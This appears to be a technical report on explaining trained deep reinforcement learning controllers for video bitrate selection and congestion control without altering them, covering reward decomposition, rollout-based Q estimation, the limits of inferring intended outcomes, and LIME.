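# Explaining trained deep reinforcement learning controllers without modifying them

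## What it means to explain a controller from the outside

A deep reinforcement learning controller is a neural network that has learned by trial and error to control a system. It reads the system's state, chooses an action, and repeats this with each state that follows. Engineers have trained such controllers to choose the picture quality of a video stream, set the rate at which a computer sends data into the Internet, and assign incoming jobs to servers. These networks can do better than hand-written rules, but nobody can tell from their parameters why they made a decision. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* that even the engineers who build a network cannot tell from its mathematics how it will arrive at a particular decision.

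A post-hoc explainer is a method applied after training to explain a controller's decisions. This report is mainly about explainers that leave the controller unchanged. They use records of its behaviour, its responses to test inputs or simulated runs, and some also read values inside the network. Other approaches alter the controller or its training so that it produces an explanation along with each action.

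### Streaming video as the running example

Streaming services cut a video into chunks a few seconds long and encode each chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate means a sharper picture and a larger file. The player downloads chunks in order into a buffer while playback drains it, and the video stalls if the buffer runs empty. Adaptive bitrate streaming is the task of choosing the next chunk's bitrate as the connection speed changes unpredictably.

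In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained a neural network, Pensieve, to make this choice. Before each download, its input, or state, is the throughput and download times of the past eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at every available bitrate, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left and the bitrate of the last chunk. The action is the next bitrate, one of six between 0.3 and 4.3 megabits per second (Mbps) in their main tests. A policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions. Pensieve's policy assigns a probability to each bitrate.

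After every chunk the controller in training receives a reward, a number that scores the result. For chunk *n* it is

$$r_n = q(R_n) - \mu T_n - |q(R_n) - q(R_{n-1})|$$

where R is the bitrate, q(R) the quality a viewer perceives, and T the seconds of stalling. The last term penalises jumps in quality. In the simplest version q(R) is just the bitrate in Mbps and μ is 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels a whole chunk at the top bitrate.

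Much of a decision's effect on reward comes later. Suppose the last chunk played at 1.85 Mbps, the buffer holds ten seconds, and the connection carries a steady 3 Mbps. Moving up to 4.3 Mbps earns 4.3 for quality and loses 2.45 for the change, which leaves 1.85, the same as staying put. The gain comes from the following chunks, which keep the high quality without another penalty for changing. But each four-second chunk at 4.3 Mbps takes about 5.7 seconds to download, which shrinks the buffer by 1.7 seconds, so the fourth arrives almost a second too late and loses about 4 points.

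The return is the sum of all these rewards with later ones discounted, G = Σ γᵗ rₜ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Pensieve's is 0.99, which means that a reward 100 chunks ahead counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The action-value function gives the expected return of starting in state *s* with action *a* and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

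The symbol E stands for the average over all runs that begin with *s* and *a*. Only the first action in this definition can be chosen freely. It can therefore be a counterfactual action, one that the controller could have taken but did not, in which case Q is the expected return from deviating once and then resuming normal behaviour. Since the streaming reward is a sum of three components, Q splits into one number each for quality, quality change and stalling, which together form the decomposed return.

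Pensieve trains two networks, an actor that produces the bitrate probabilities and a critic that estimates the expected return from a state. Only the actor runs after training, so the deployed controller contains no explicit forecast of the return, although training pushed it towards actions with high returns. An explainer that reports Q shows an operator what an action leads to, but not whether the network's computation depended on those consequences.

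In *Plume*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed Gelato, a Pensieve-style controller that takes in a longer history of stalls and the sizes and picture quality of the next five chunks. They trained it on network recordings rebalanced so that rare, slow connections came up more often. One Gelato controller from this training ran under the code name maguro on Puffer, a public website that streams live television and randomly assigns viewers to different bitrate algorithms. Over the year from October 2022, maguro stalled 75% less than CausalSim's tuned algorithm, one of the strongest on the site, and delivered better picture quality.

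### Congestion control and continuous actions

A streaming controller chooses from a few options, whereas the action in congestion control is a number on a continuous scale. An Internet sender must decide how fast to transmit. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, and sending too fast causes delay and lost packets. As *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (2022) notes, the sender's machine makes this decision while the congestion happens somewhere in the network. The sender therefore has to infer congestion from the acknowledgements it receives.

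Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained Aurora for this task, a small network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. Its state is a short history of three statistics: how quickly latency is changing, latency relative to the lowest value so far on the connection, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Its output *a* changes the sending rate *x*:

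$$x_t = \begin{cases} x_{t-1}(1+\alpha a_t) & a_t \ge 0 \\ x_{t-1}/(1-\alpha a_t) & a_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

With α at 0.025, an output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%. The reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a proportion. A rise of one percentage point in loss lowers the reward as much as a drop of two packets per second in throughput.

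*Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora used 93% of a link of varying capacity, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC, the hand-written algorithm that Linux uses by default. Part of the advantage appears on links that drop packets at random. CUBIC halves its rate at every loss, whereas a controller from Jay and colleagues' framework often speeds up after one. Jay and colleagues suggest that a history of sending rates and losses could distinguish random losses from congestion losses, because only congestion losses depend on the sending rate. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on what engineers know about computer networks and doesn't establish which signals the trained neural network uses.

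The point matters because Aurora was trained in a narrow setting. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) reports training more than 100 Aurora agents in the original setting, with one sender, one receiver and one link. Jay and colleagues found that their controller worked well at bandwidths more than twenty times above its training range, but poorly on links with one millisecond of latency, where their test system added timing noise that was absent in training. An operator who knew what the network relied on might have predicted this.

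### What an operator asks

*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) starts with two streaming states. In both, chunk sizes and download times have been fluctuating while the buffer has held steady, so the two histories look much alike to a person. The controller chooses medium quality in one and high quality in the other. An operator looking at these records wants to know why the controller chose a particular action, why it didn't choose another, and why it acted differently in two such similar states.

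"Why this action?" is the least specific of these questions because it can be answered in more than one way. One answer could be a list of the inputs that mattered most, which an attribution provides by scoring each input feature's contribution to the decision. Another could be an account of the action's expected result.

Answering "Why not that one?" requires contrasting the chosen action with an alternative. The contrast may concern the input (what would have had to differ for the controller to choose high quality?) or the consequences (what would high quality have led to?). When the action is continuous, the operator has to name the alternative, because Aurora could have chosen any of infinitely many rates, and the answer may be different for a rate 10% lower than for one 50% lower.

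The comparison across states is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose an explainer ranks buffer level and recent download times highest in both states. Both rankings may be correct without explaining to the operator why the bitrates differ. The explanation has to identify a difference between the two states and connect it to the change in action.

### An environment with an outside process

Two almost identical streaming states can have very different futures, because the connection may collapse after one of them and hold up after the other. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, gave this situation a formal definition. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states S, actions A, a transition rule, a reward *r* and a discount γ. An input-driven one adds a set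 of outside inputs Z and splits the transition in two. In the notation of *CrystalBox*,

$$P(s_{t+1}, z_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z_t) = P_s(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z_{t+1})\; P_z(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)$$

The state transition P_s describes how the system responds to an action under given conditions, and the input transition P_z describes how those conditions develop. Only P_s depends on the action, so the controller does not affect the outside process. (Mao and colleagues index the inputs one step earlier and allow P_z to depend on the whole input history.)

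In streaming the two halves differ enormously in difficulty. P_s is close to schoolroom arithmetic. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, write the buffer after a download as

$$b_{t+1} = \max(0,\ b_t - s_t/c_t) + T$$

where here *s* is the size of the chunk, *c* the throughput and T the length of the chunk in seconds. P_z is the behaviour of the Internet. Developers mostly avoid modelling it and replay traces instead, recorded sequences of the outside inputs. The simulator looks up the next value in the recording and computes the rest. This works in training, when the whole recording is at hand. At the moment of a live decision nobody has the rest of the trace.

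Mao and colleagues use an example with two servers and a stream of jobs to show how much the outside process can hide. The best policy is to send each job to the shorter queue. But a burst of large jobs after a good choice can make the return poor, and a quiet spell can make a bad choice look good. When they compared each outcome with the outcome expected under the same sequence of arrivals, the variance of their training signal fell by a factor of 50. A single observed outcome is therefore weak evidence about an action. Explaining the action requires many possible futures, or a comparison of both actions under the same arrivals.

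Replaying a recorded throughput trace can also introduce error. The throughput a past stream achieved depended partly on the bitrates it chose, because a connection needs time to get up to speed and small chunks finish before it does. In the Pensieve work, Mao and colleagues saw this on an emulated 6 Mbps link, where streams at lower bitrates got lower throughput. They removed the effect by switching off the server setting that made connections restart slowly after a pause. Alomar and colleagues encountered the problem at scale when they tuned an existing streaming algorithm and deployed it on Puffer. It stalled 0.7 times as much as a simple rule that follows the buffer level, while a simulator that replayed recorded throughput had predicted 1.34 times as much. It would be better to record the capacity of the path, which the choice of bitrate does not affect, but the logs do not contain it.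 An answer to "why not that one?" that comes from replay therefore inherits an error, which may well be largest for alternatives far from what the recorded algorithm chose.

An explainer that draws futures at random from recorded traces will rarely include the events an operator most wants to understand, such as stalls. Patel and colleagues report in *Plume* that in eight months of Puffer data, low-bandwidth traces made up less than 20% of the total, and only 4% of these contained any stall.

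### Kinds of explanation, and three ways to judge one

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way of sorting them, though some distinctions are common. One is between post-hoc explanation and intrinsic interpretability, where a person can read the policy itself, such as a small decision tree. Another is between local explanations, which account for one decision, and global explanations, which describe the whole policy. The operator's questions above are all local, but someone deciding whether to deploy the controller would want a global explanation.

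Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, use a division that fits this subject better. They distinguish policies that are interpretable by design, methods that adapt the learning algorithm so that it also produces explanations, and methods that draw insight from a trained policy without changing it. Surrogates, which are simpler models trained to imitate the controller, belong in the third group as long as they are used only to explain it. An operator who replaces the controller with its surrogate has deployed a different controller, which may perform differently.

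Fidelity is one of three merits of an explanation that are easy to confuse. It is closeness to the quantity that the explainer approximates. If *f* is the complicated function and *g* the simple stand-in, one common measure is the distance ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ over the inputs of interest. Here *f* is the controller's choice of action if the explainer is a surrogate, and Q if it predicts consequences. No one can look up the true value of Q, so Patel and colleagues estimate it in *CrystalBox* by running the controller on held-out traces. Their fidelity figures are therefore relative to a simulator.

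An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drives the controller's decision. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. For example, the buffer is usually fuller when recent download times are short, so a decision tree that splits on buffer level could match Pensieve's bitrate in nearly every recorded state even if the network's output depended mainly on download times. The operator would discover the mistake only when buffer level and download times were no longer correlated.

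An explanation's usefulness to people is separate from its faithfulness. A crude summary may help an engineer find a fault, while a faithful list of 200 attributions may help nobody. Evidence on usefulness has long been limited. Hickling and colleagues describe two earlier reviews. One covered 25 papers and found little testing and explanations that overloaded the reader. The other found that a good explanation is hard to define.

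### Levels of access

Many explainers are called "model-agnostic", meaning that they work on any policy whatever its architecture or training algorithm. They may still need more than the policy itself. Deproost and colleagues call their method model-agnostic, and it does not need the controller's internal structure, but it requires recorded state-action pairs and the critic network from training. A company that runs a controller like Pensieve may have received only the actor, in which case it could not use this method.

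The table sets out the levels from the least intrusive to the most.

| Access level | What the user of the explainer must have | An explainer that works at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Recorded states and actions | Policy graph: similar states become nodes, and observed transitions become edges with their frequencies |
| Queries | The ability to feed the controller chosen inputs | LIME: a linear function fitted to the controller's responses around one input |
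| Simulator | The ability to run the controller forward on traces | Averaged rollouts (simulated runs) that begin with each candidate action |
| Embeddings | The vectors by which the network represents inputs internally | CrystalBox: a separate network that predicts the decomposed return |
| Gradients | Derivatives computed through the network | Grad-CAM: a map of the input regions that influence an output |
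| Retraining | The right to change how the controller learns | Reward decomposition: a controller that learns one Q function for each reward component |

The order is only rough, since someone can have a simulator without being able to see inside the network, or the reverse. A researcher may have the network file but no traces, while a supplier's customer may have years of traces but no way to inspect the network. Explainers also combine levels of access. For example, CrystalBox always needs a simulator with traces, and uses the embeddings to learn from fewer samples.

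More importantly, the levels differ in which questions they let an operator answer. Logs show what the controller did and what followed. If it always chose medium quality in a certain kind of state, the logs contain nothing about high quality there. Queries also show what the controller would do with other inputs. LIME, for example, samples inputs near the state in question, weights them by closeness, fits a linear function to the controller's outputs and uses the coefficients as attributions. An operator can learn from this that a fuller buffer would have changed the choice to high quality, but not whether high quality would have caused a stall, because the controller's output doesn't include the consequences. Finding that out requires modeling or simulating the system, with all the difficulties of the outside process. Gradients, like queries, show how the output depends on the input. They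 are quicker to compute than the outputs for thousands of test inputs, but they describe only very small changes around the current state.

### Why operators want a validated controller left alone

Operators cannot easily switch to a controller retrained to provide explanations, even if retraining gives the fullest access, because it takes a lot of work to find out whether the new controller is as good as the old one.

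The Puffer experiment shows most clearly how hard it is to test a changed controller. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) reports streaming 14.2 years of video to 56,000 users over eight months. Pensieve had beaten its rivals in its designers' own tests, but in this live trial it did not outperform the simple buffer rule. It stalled slightly less but delivered a somewhat worse picture. Its good results in simulation did not carry over, so simulation alone isn't enough to certify a changed controller. Live testing is slow because connection speeds and stalls vary so widely that even a year of data for each algorithm would not reliably reveal a 20% improvement in stalling, and a similar deterioration could go unnoticed for just as long.

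The result of retraining also depends partly on luck. Patel and colleagues trained four copies of Gelato from different random starting points and sent the best to Puffer. Yan and colleagues trained six versions of Pensieve under different settings and picked one after trying them by hand on real networks. An operator has validated one set of parameters selected in this way, and training again with an explanation module attached produces a different set, which the operator has not validated.

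Alomar and colleagues observe that even large network operators can test only a fraction of their ideas in live trials, because the trials are slow and may disrupt the service or breach agreements about its quality. An explainer that reads logs or runs on a copy of the controller needs no live trial to show that viewers will get the same bitrates as before. But one that shares a machine with the live controller needs at least a timing check, because a late bitrate decision can cause the stall it was meant to prevent.

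## What can be proved about explaining a fixed policy

An explainer that only reads a controller cannot lower its performance, and the proof takes a few lines. Let θ stand for the controller's parameters and π_θ(a | s) for the probability that it chooses action *a* in state *s*. In an input-driven environment, a run τ is a whole sequence of states, actions and outside inputs, and its probability is

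$$p(\tau) = p(s_0, z_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; P_s(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z_{t+1})\; P_z(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)$$

The explainer appears in none of these factors. As long as it does not change the parameters, the inputs or the chosen actions, every possible run keeps its probability. The average return, the stalling rate and any other statistic of the runs therefore stay the same. Patel and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they write that CrystalBox does not sacrifice the controller's performance.

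### Conditions and remaining costs

The argument fails if the explainer changes the controller's parameters. This happens when a predictor shares layers with the controller and gradients from the predictor's loss update those layers. A predictor that uses embeddings from a frozen copy of the network avoids the problem.

Overriding a controller's actions also creates a new policy. For example, a monitor that predicts a playback stall and substitutes a lower bitrate may be useful, but the controller and monitor together need their own validation.

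The last condition is that the explainer must not delay the controller. Patel and colleagues measured a latency below 10 milliseconds for CrystalBox and between 50 and 250 milliseconds for explanations computed from fresh rollouts. A delay of 250 milliseconds has little effect on a player with ten seconds of video in its buffer, but an Internet sender may need to change its rate several times in those 250 milliseconds. Running the explainer on another machine, with copies of the states, keeps it from delaying the controller.

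This argument has no bearing on the quality of the explanation, since it would apply equally to a program that printed random numbers beside each decision.

The operator still has to run the rollouts and pay for the computing. The operator also has to refit the explainer whenever the controller changes, because Qᵖ is specific to the policy *p*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes value functions that take the policy as an input. Such a function could in principle work for an updated controller without refitting, but it would have to be trained on many policies instead of one.

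### Why the return splits into components

Suppose the reward is a sum of components, r = Σ r_c, where *c* runs over quality, quality change and stalling. Substituting this sum into the definition of Q gives

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c r_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_c \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where every expectation starts from state *s* and action *a*. The middle step uses the linearity of expectation: the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on one another. Stalls and bitrate drops often occur together, and the identity holds anyway. It requires only that the expected returns be finite, which bounded rewards and a discount below 1 ensure.

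The derivation doesn't require finding the best action or listing the alternatives, so it holds for any fixed policy, good or bad, whether the policy picks one action or samples from a distribution. For a continuous action such as Aurora's rate change, the average over actions becomes an integral, which is also linear.

However, all the components must come from the same policy. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that, for agents that learn one Q-function per component, this must be the global policy, computed from the summed Q-values. Suppose one action scores 3 for quality and −4 for stalling, while another scores 2 for quality and 0 for stalling. Taking the best value of each component separately gives 3 + 0 = 3, but the actions' actual totals are −1 and 2.

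The components can be as complicated as the designer likes, provided they add up to the reward. Pensieve's penalty for quality changes contains an absolute value, so it is nonlinear, but it is still one term of a sum. A reward equal to throughput divided by latency can't be split into a throughput term plus a latency term. Its logarithm can, but an agent that maximises the expected sum of logarithms is solving a different problem.

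Components can also be weighted, giving Q = Σ w_c Q_c. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that the weights can vary without changing what the component predictors have to learn. An operator could raise the stalling penalty from 4.3 to 10 and immediately recalculate the existing controller's score, but this would not show how a controller retrained with the new penalty would behave.

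Researchers first used reward decomposition to speed up learning, and later used it for explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) cites work from 2003 and 2017 on the earlier use. The identity guarantees that the components sum to the total, but more than one set of components can satisfy it. A designer could merge quality and quality change into "picture experience" and get two numbers instead of three, with the same total but a different explanation.

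### A three-step example

In an invented example, a stream has three chunks left and the discount factor is 0.9. The previous chunk played at medium bitrate, and the controller keeps whichever bitrate it chooses next until the end. The reward for quality at each step is 2 at medium bitrate and 3 at high. If the controller chooses high, 1 is subtracted at the first step for the switch and 4 at the second for a stall.

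Choosing medium gives a return of 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 5.42. Choosing high gives 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13 for quality, minus 1 for the switch and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for the stall, for a total of 3.53. If the connection slows down in only one trace in four, the expected stalling penalty falls to 0.9 and high has the larger return, 6.23.

| Component | Medium | High, every trace stalls | High, one trace in four stalls |
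|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 5.42 | 8.13 | 8.13 |
| Quality change | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Stalling | 0 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Return | 5.42 | 3.53 | 6.23 |

An operator who asks "Why not high?" can find the answer in the stalling row. High is better as long as fewer than 47.5% of the traces stall, since 8.13 − 1 − 3.6 × 0.475 = 5.42. The expected loss of 0.9 is an average over streams that stall and lose 3.6 and streams that don't stall and lose nothing.

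The same linearity lets us split the expected return by time step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses it to show both when a policy receives rewards and which kind they are. If the stall is certain, both bitrates earn 2 at the first step, because the high bitrate gains 3 but loses 1 for switching. The high bitrate then falls 2.7 behind at the second step and recovers 0.81 at the third. An explanation based only on the immediate reward would show no difference between the two actions.

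The example also shows why an explainer goes out of date when the controller is updated. Suppose an update makes the controller return to medium after one chunk at high bitrate, which avoids the stall but adds another switching penalty of 1. Choosing high then returns 2 + 0.9 × (2 − 1) + 0.81 × 2 = 4.52 instead of 3.53. The state and the first action are the same, but the old explanation is wrong because the controller's later behaviour has changed.

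### Estimating the return from rollouts

In practice nobody knows the probability of a stall in advance, so the explainer estimates the return by Monte Carlo policy evaluation. *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the procedure. To evaluate an action in a state, the explainer starts many runs in that state, takes the action and then follows the policy to the end. It adds up the discounted rewards in each run and averages the totals. For a decomposed return, it adds up each component separately in the same runs.

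An operator can evaluate a state using a program that samples what happens next, without a formula for the probabilities. The computation required for one state doesn't depend on how many other states exist, which suits an operator who wants to understand a single decision.

Each sampled return is an unbiased estimate of Q, because Q is by definition the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. If *n* runs are sampled independently with those probabilities, the standard deviation of the error in their average return is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

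An unbiased sample can still be far from the truth. If one trace in four stalls, a single run of the high bitrate returns either 7.13 or 3.53, although the mean is 6.23, and there is a one-in-four chance that it makes high look worse than medium. Four runs are no safer, because there is about a 26% chance that two or more stall, which is enough to reverse the ranking. With twenty runs the risk falls to about 1.4%. Rare events are harder to estimate. If one trace in a hundred stalls, there is a 37% chance that a sample of a hundred traces contains no stall.

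Randomness over a long future makes it harder to estimate how much one action changes the return. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a walker on a line. At each step the walker tries to move one place forward or back, a fair coin flip decides whether it is also pushed one place forward or back, and the reward is its net movement in that step. If the walker always tries to move forward after the first step, then choosing forward rather than back on the first step raises the expected return by exactly 2. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the coin flips alone give the return a standard deviation of about 7, so estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 400 independent runs of each action.

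If both actions face the same sequence of coin tosses, a single pair of runs gives the exact answer. Mao and colleagues prove that, given what the controller observes, future inputs are independent of its action, which justifies this pairing. Recorded throughput is only partly independent in this sense, because the stream's own bitrates affected it.

### When the estimates converge

Patel and colleagues state that CrystalBox will converge to the true Q-function because it is a special case of Monte Carlo policy evaluation. The textbook proof assumes a separate average for each state and action, and that the number of visits to each goes to infinity. Sutton and Barto's example is a blackjack policy with 200 states, whose values are approximated very well after 500,000 simulated games. A streaming state contains dozens of measured quantities and hardly ever recurs exactly. CrystalBox therefore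 has to fit a neural network to returns from many different states, and its convergence depends on conditions that the textbook proof does not establish.

The predictor needs enough data on every action of interest. A controller that always chooses the same action in a given state produces no returns for the others, however long it runs. Sutton and Barto solve this by starting some runs with each possible action, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible in a live system. If actions are continuous, there are infinitely many alternatives, so the predictor has to generalise from the ones it has seen.

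The predictor also needs enough capacity and the right information. Minimising squared error leads it towards the average return for each input, if it can represent this average and training finds it. If the input is the controller's embedding instead of the full state, the average covers all states with the same embedding. Suppose a controller picks the lowest bitrate whenever the buffer holds less than five seconds. Its network could represent buffers of one second and four seconds identically without making worse decisions. The two states carry very different risks of a stall, but a predictor that saw only the embedding would give them the same forecast.

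Finally, the traces must come in the right proportions. Mao and colleagues show that a controller which does not observe the outside inputs faces a partially observed process. The value of an action in an observed state is therefore an average over hidden conditions:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\; Q^{\pi}(s,a,z)$$

Here *z* is a possible sequence of inputs, and P(z | s) is its probability given what the controller has seen. In the three-step example, suppose a quarter of live connections stall but half of the training traces do. The estimate for high bitrate then converges to 8.13 − 1 − 1.8 = 5.33, just below medium's 5.42. More data from the same collection only makes the operator more certain of the wrong ranking. Patel and colleagues call their samples unbiased, which is correct for the collection of traces they draw from, but correct for live connections only if the collection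 has the same mix.

What the predictor learns also depends on where the rollouts stop. In their appendix, Patel and colleagues cut the sum after five steps to limit its variance, reasoning that an action's effects in such systems usually appear quickly. The components still add up, but to a five-step return rather than the full Q. In the earlier Pensieve calculation, the stall came on the fourth chunk, within the limit. If the buffer held fifteen seconds instead of ten, the first late chunk would be the seventh, and a five-step explanation would show no stalling.

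### What Q-values cannot reveal

Rollouts estimate what happens when a policy runs. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, wanted instead to recover the outcome an agent intended when it chose an action. By this they mean the future states that contributed to the agent's Q-value estimate during training. They argue that no general post-hoc method can recover these states.

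The setting is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of Q-values. After each step, it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the highest Q-value in the next state. The table stores one number for each state and action, but doesn't record which states contributed to that number.

Yau and colleagues' proof uses a start state with two actions, one leading to an upper state and the other to a lower state. In each of these states, one action earns a final reward of 2 and the other earns 1. With no discounting, both first actions are worth 2, so two routes are optimal, and the start state's value does not show which one the agent expects to follow. Their theorem is that a post-hoc interpretation is impossible in any environment with more than one optimal policy.

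The example supports a weaker claim than the theorem's wording suggests. Once an operator names the first action and knows the map, only one optimal continuation remains, so the only ambiguity is which of two equally good actions the agent will take. A different construction remains ambiguous even when the operator has this information.

Two streaming agents each choose between medium and high bitrate. The first step earns no reward, and there is no discounting. Both agents have learned from other streams that a full buffer is worth 8, a half-full one 4 and an empty one 0. In the first agent's training, high bitrate from the start state always led to a half-full buffer, while in the second's it led to a full buffer half the time and an empty one otherwise, so both agents value high bitrate at 4. If medium bitrate led to a state worth 3 in both cases, the agents' tables are identical and both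 choose high.

An explainer that receives only the table must give the same answer for both agents. But one agent's value comes from a safe, middling outcome and the other's from a gamble, so the answer is wrong for at least one of them. No algorithm can avoid this error using the table alone, because the table doesn't show which kind of outcome produced the value.

The proof rules out any method that is guaranteed to work from Q-values alone, but it doesn't show that every explanation will be wrong or that other evidence is useless. A deep network's hidden layers may preserve some information about likely future states, though nothing guarantees it. The obstacle is the loss of information rather than explaining the agent after training, so a complete training log would be enough for a Q-learning agent. Someone could replay every update and count the states that contributed.

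An explainer has even less to work from with a controller like Pensieve, whose deployed actor outputs no Q-values at all.

### Recording expectations during training

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to save the missing information as the agent learns. Beside the Q-table they keep a belief map H, which records for each state and action the discounted number of future visits to every other state-action pair. Whenever Q-learning updates an entry, the map receives a matching update:

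$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1}, a^*)\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate, **1** is a table with a one at the current state and action and zeros elsewhere, and *a\** is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. In the two-agent case, the first agent's map would put a weight of 1 on the half-full buffer, and the second agent's would put 0.5 each on the full and empty buffers.

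Multiplying the expected visits by the reward for each visit and adding up the results gives the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this holds throughout training. It holds at the start because the table of expected visits, H, and the table of Q-values, Q, contain only zeros. Each update mixes the old entry, the current step and the next state's entry in the same proportions for H as for Q, so if the equality holds before an update, it still holds afterward.

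The proof requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state and action. Blackjack violates this because the same hand can win or lose, so Yau and colleagues added separate final states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. The proof also requires both tables to start at zero. Neural networks start with random parameters, which breaks the first step of the induction, so the guarantee does not extend to deep Q-learning. Yau and colleagues still trained deep versions on two simple tasks and found the resulting maps informative.

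The size of the map is a further obstacle. Their taxi task, in which an agent collects and delivers a passenger on a small grid, has 500 states and six actions, so a full map relating all 3,000 state-action pairs to one another needs nine million entries. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they divided the continuous measurements into 162 bins. They acknowledge that the method suits small problems best, and suggest recording visits to a few human-defined concepts instead of individual states.

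This method's updates use only the transitions that the agent experiences, so Patel and colleagues are mistaken to list it among those that need a precise model of the environment. It does need access to the training loop. The map reads the Q-table without feeding anything back, so adding it from the start would not alter what the agent learns. But an operator whose controller is already trained would have to repeat the training and validate the result again. Yau and colleagues warn that beliefs recorded for one agent need not apply to another, even one trained in a similar way.

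### Anticipated and actual consequences

The blackjack experiments show why the future an agent expects can differ from what happens when it plays. Yau and colleagues trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. For a hand worth 7 against a dealer's 5, they compared each agent's belief map with simulations of its play. The poorly trained agent's map gave too much weight to going bust, which explains why it stopped drawing cards early. The simulations cannot show that training led it to overestimate this danger, because they show only what happens in the real game when it draws a card.

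An engineer needs the belief map to find out why the agent plays timidly, but an operator deciding whether to let it play needs the simulations, because the real cards determine how much money it wins or loses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) draws a related distinction between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes. In its example, an agent follows the directions on signposts but ignores the distances, which still help an observer predict the agent's return.

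Yau and colleagues' proof therefore does not undermine rollout-based explanations that claim only to describe outcomes. Patel and colleagues sometimes claim more, describing decomposed returns as showing what the controller itself expects to happen. The returns may be close to those expectations if the controller was trained thoroughly on the same traces, but the two can differ when the traces differ. Gelato's training over-represented slow connections, so any expectation of stalling it learned would probably be too high for ordinary streams. Rollouts on ordinary traces would give the correct stalling rate but would not reveal that overestimate.

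An accurate forecast of an action's consequences does not show which of them the agent intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test: an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action at least as good. In the three-step example with one stall in four traces, high bitrate returns 6.23 and medium returns 5.42. If medium also delivered high's picture quality, it would return 8.13, more than high, so the quality counts as intended. If medium instead caused the same stalls as high, its return would fall to 4.52, still less than high's, so the stalls count as a side effect. The test uses the agent's subjective model of the world, so an operator who applies it to rollout figures assumes that the agent's expectations match them.

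*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) avoids that assumption by defining "intention" differently. Its method attributes an intention to an agent in a given state when the probability of fulfilling a specified desire from that state exceeds a threshold. An observer can estimate this probability from recorded behaviour, without access to the agent's training or Q-values. Under this definition, a controller that reliably refills its buffer after a slow spell would count as intending to refill it, even if nothing in its network represented a future buffer level.

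## Experiments that alter the controller's inputs or actions

A streaming buffer tends to be full when the connection is fast, so logs may not show whether a controller responds to buffer level or connection speed. An experimenter can find out by changing one input, holding the other fixed, and running the controller on the altered state. Similarly, an experimenter can replace some of the controller's actions in a simulator and measure how much the outcome changes.

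### LIME: a linear fit around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed LIME in 2016. Suppose a streaming controller gives the high bitrate a probability of 0.5 when the buffer holds 10 seconds and the connection carries 3 Mbps. LIME generates many altered states, such as 9 seconds with 3.1 Mbps or 12 seconds with 2.8, and records the controller's probability of choosing high in each. It gives each altered state *s′* a weight k(s, s′) that shrinks with distance from the original, and then finds the linear function *g* that minimises

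$$\sum_{s'} k(s,s')\,\left[\pi(\text{high}\mid s') - g(s')\right]^2$$

The coefficients of *g* are the attributions. If the controller outputs only its chosen action, LIME can record 1 for high and 0 for any other action. For a continuous action, such as Aurora's rate change, LIME can fit *g* to the output itself.

Suppose *g* rises by 0.08 for each extra second of buffer and by 0.2 for each extra Mbps of throughput. The buffer may still matter more, despite its smaller coefficient. If the buffer typically varies by 5 seconds and throughput by 0.5 Mbps, the buffer usually changes *g* by 0.4 and throughput changes it by 0.1.

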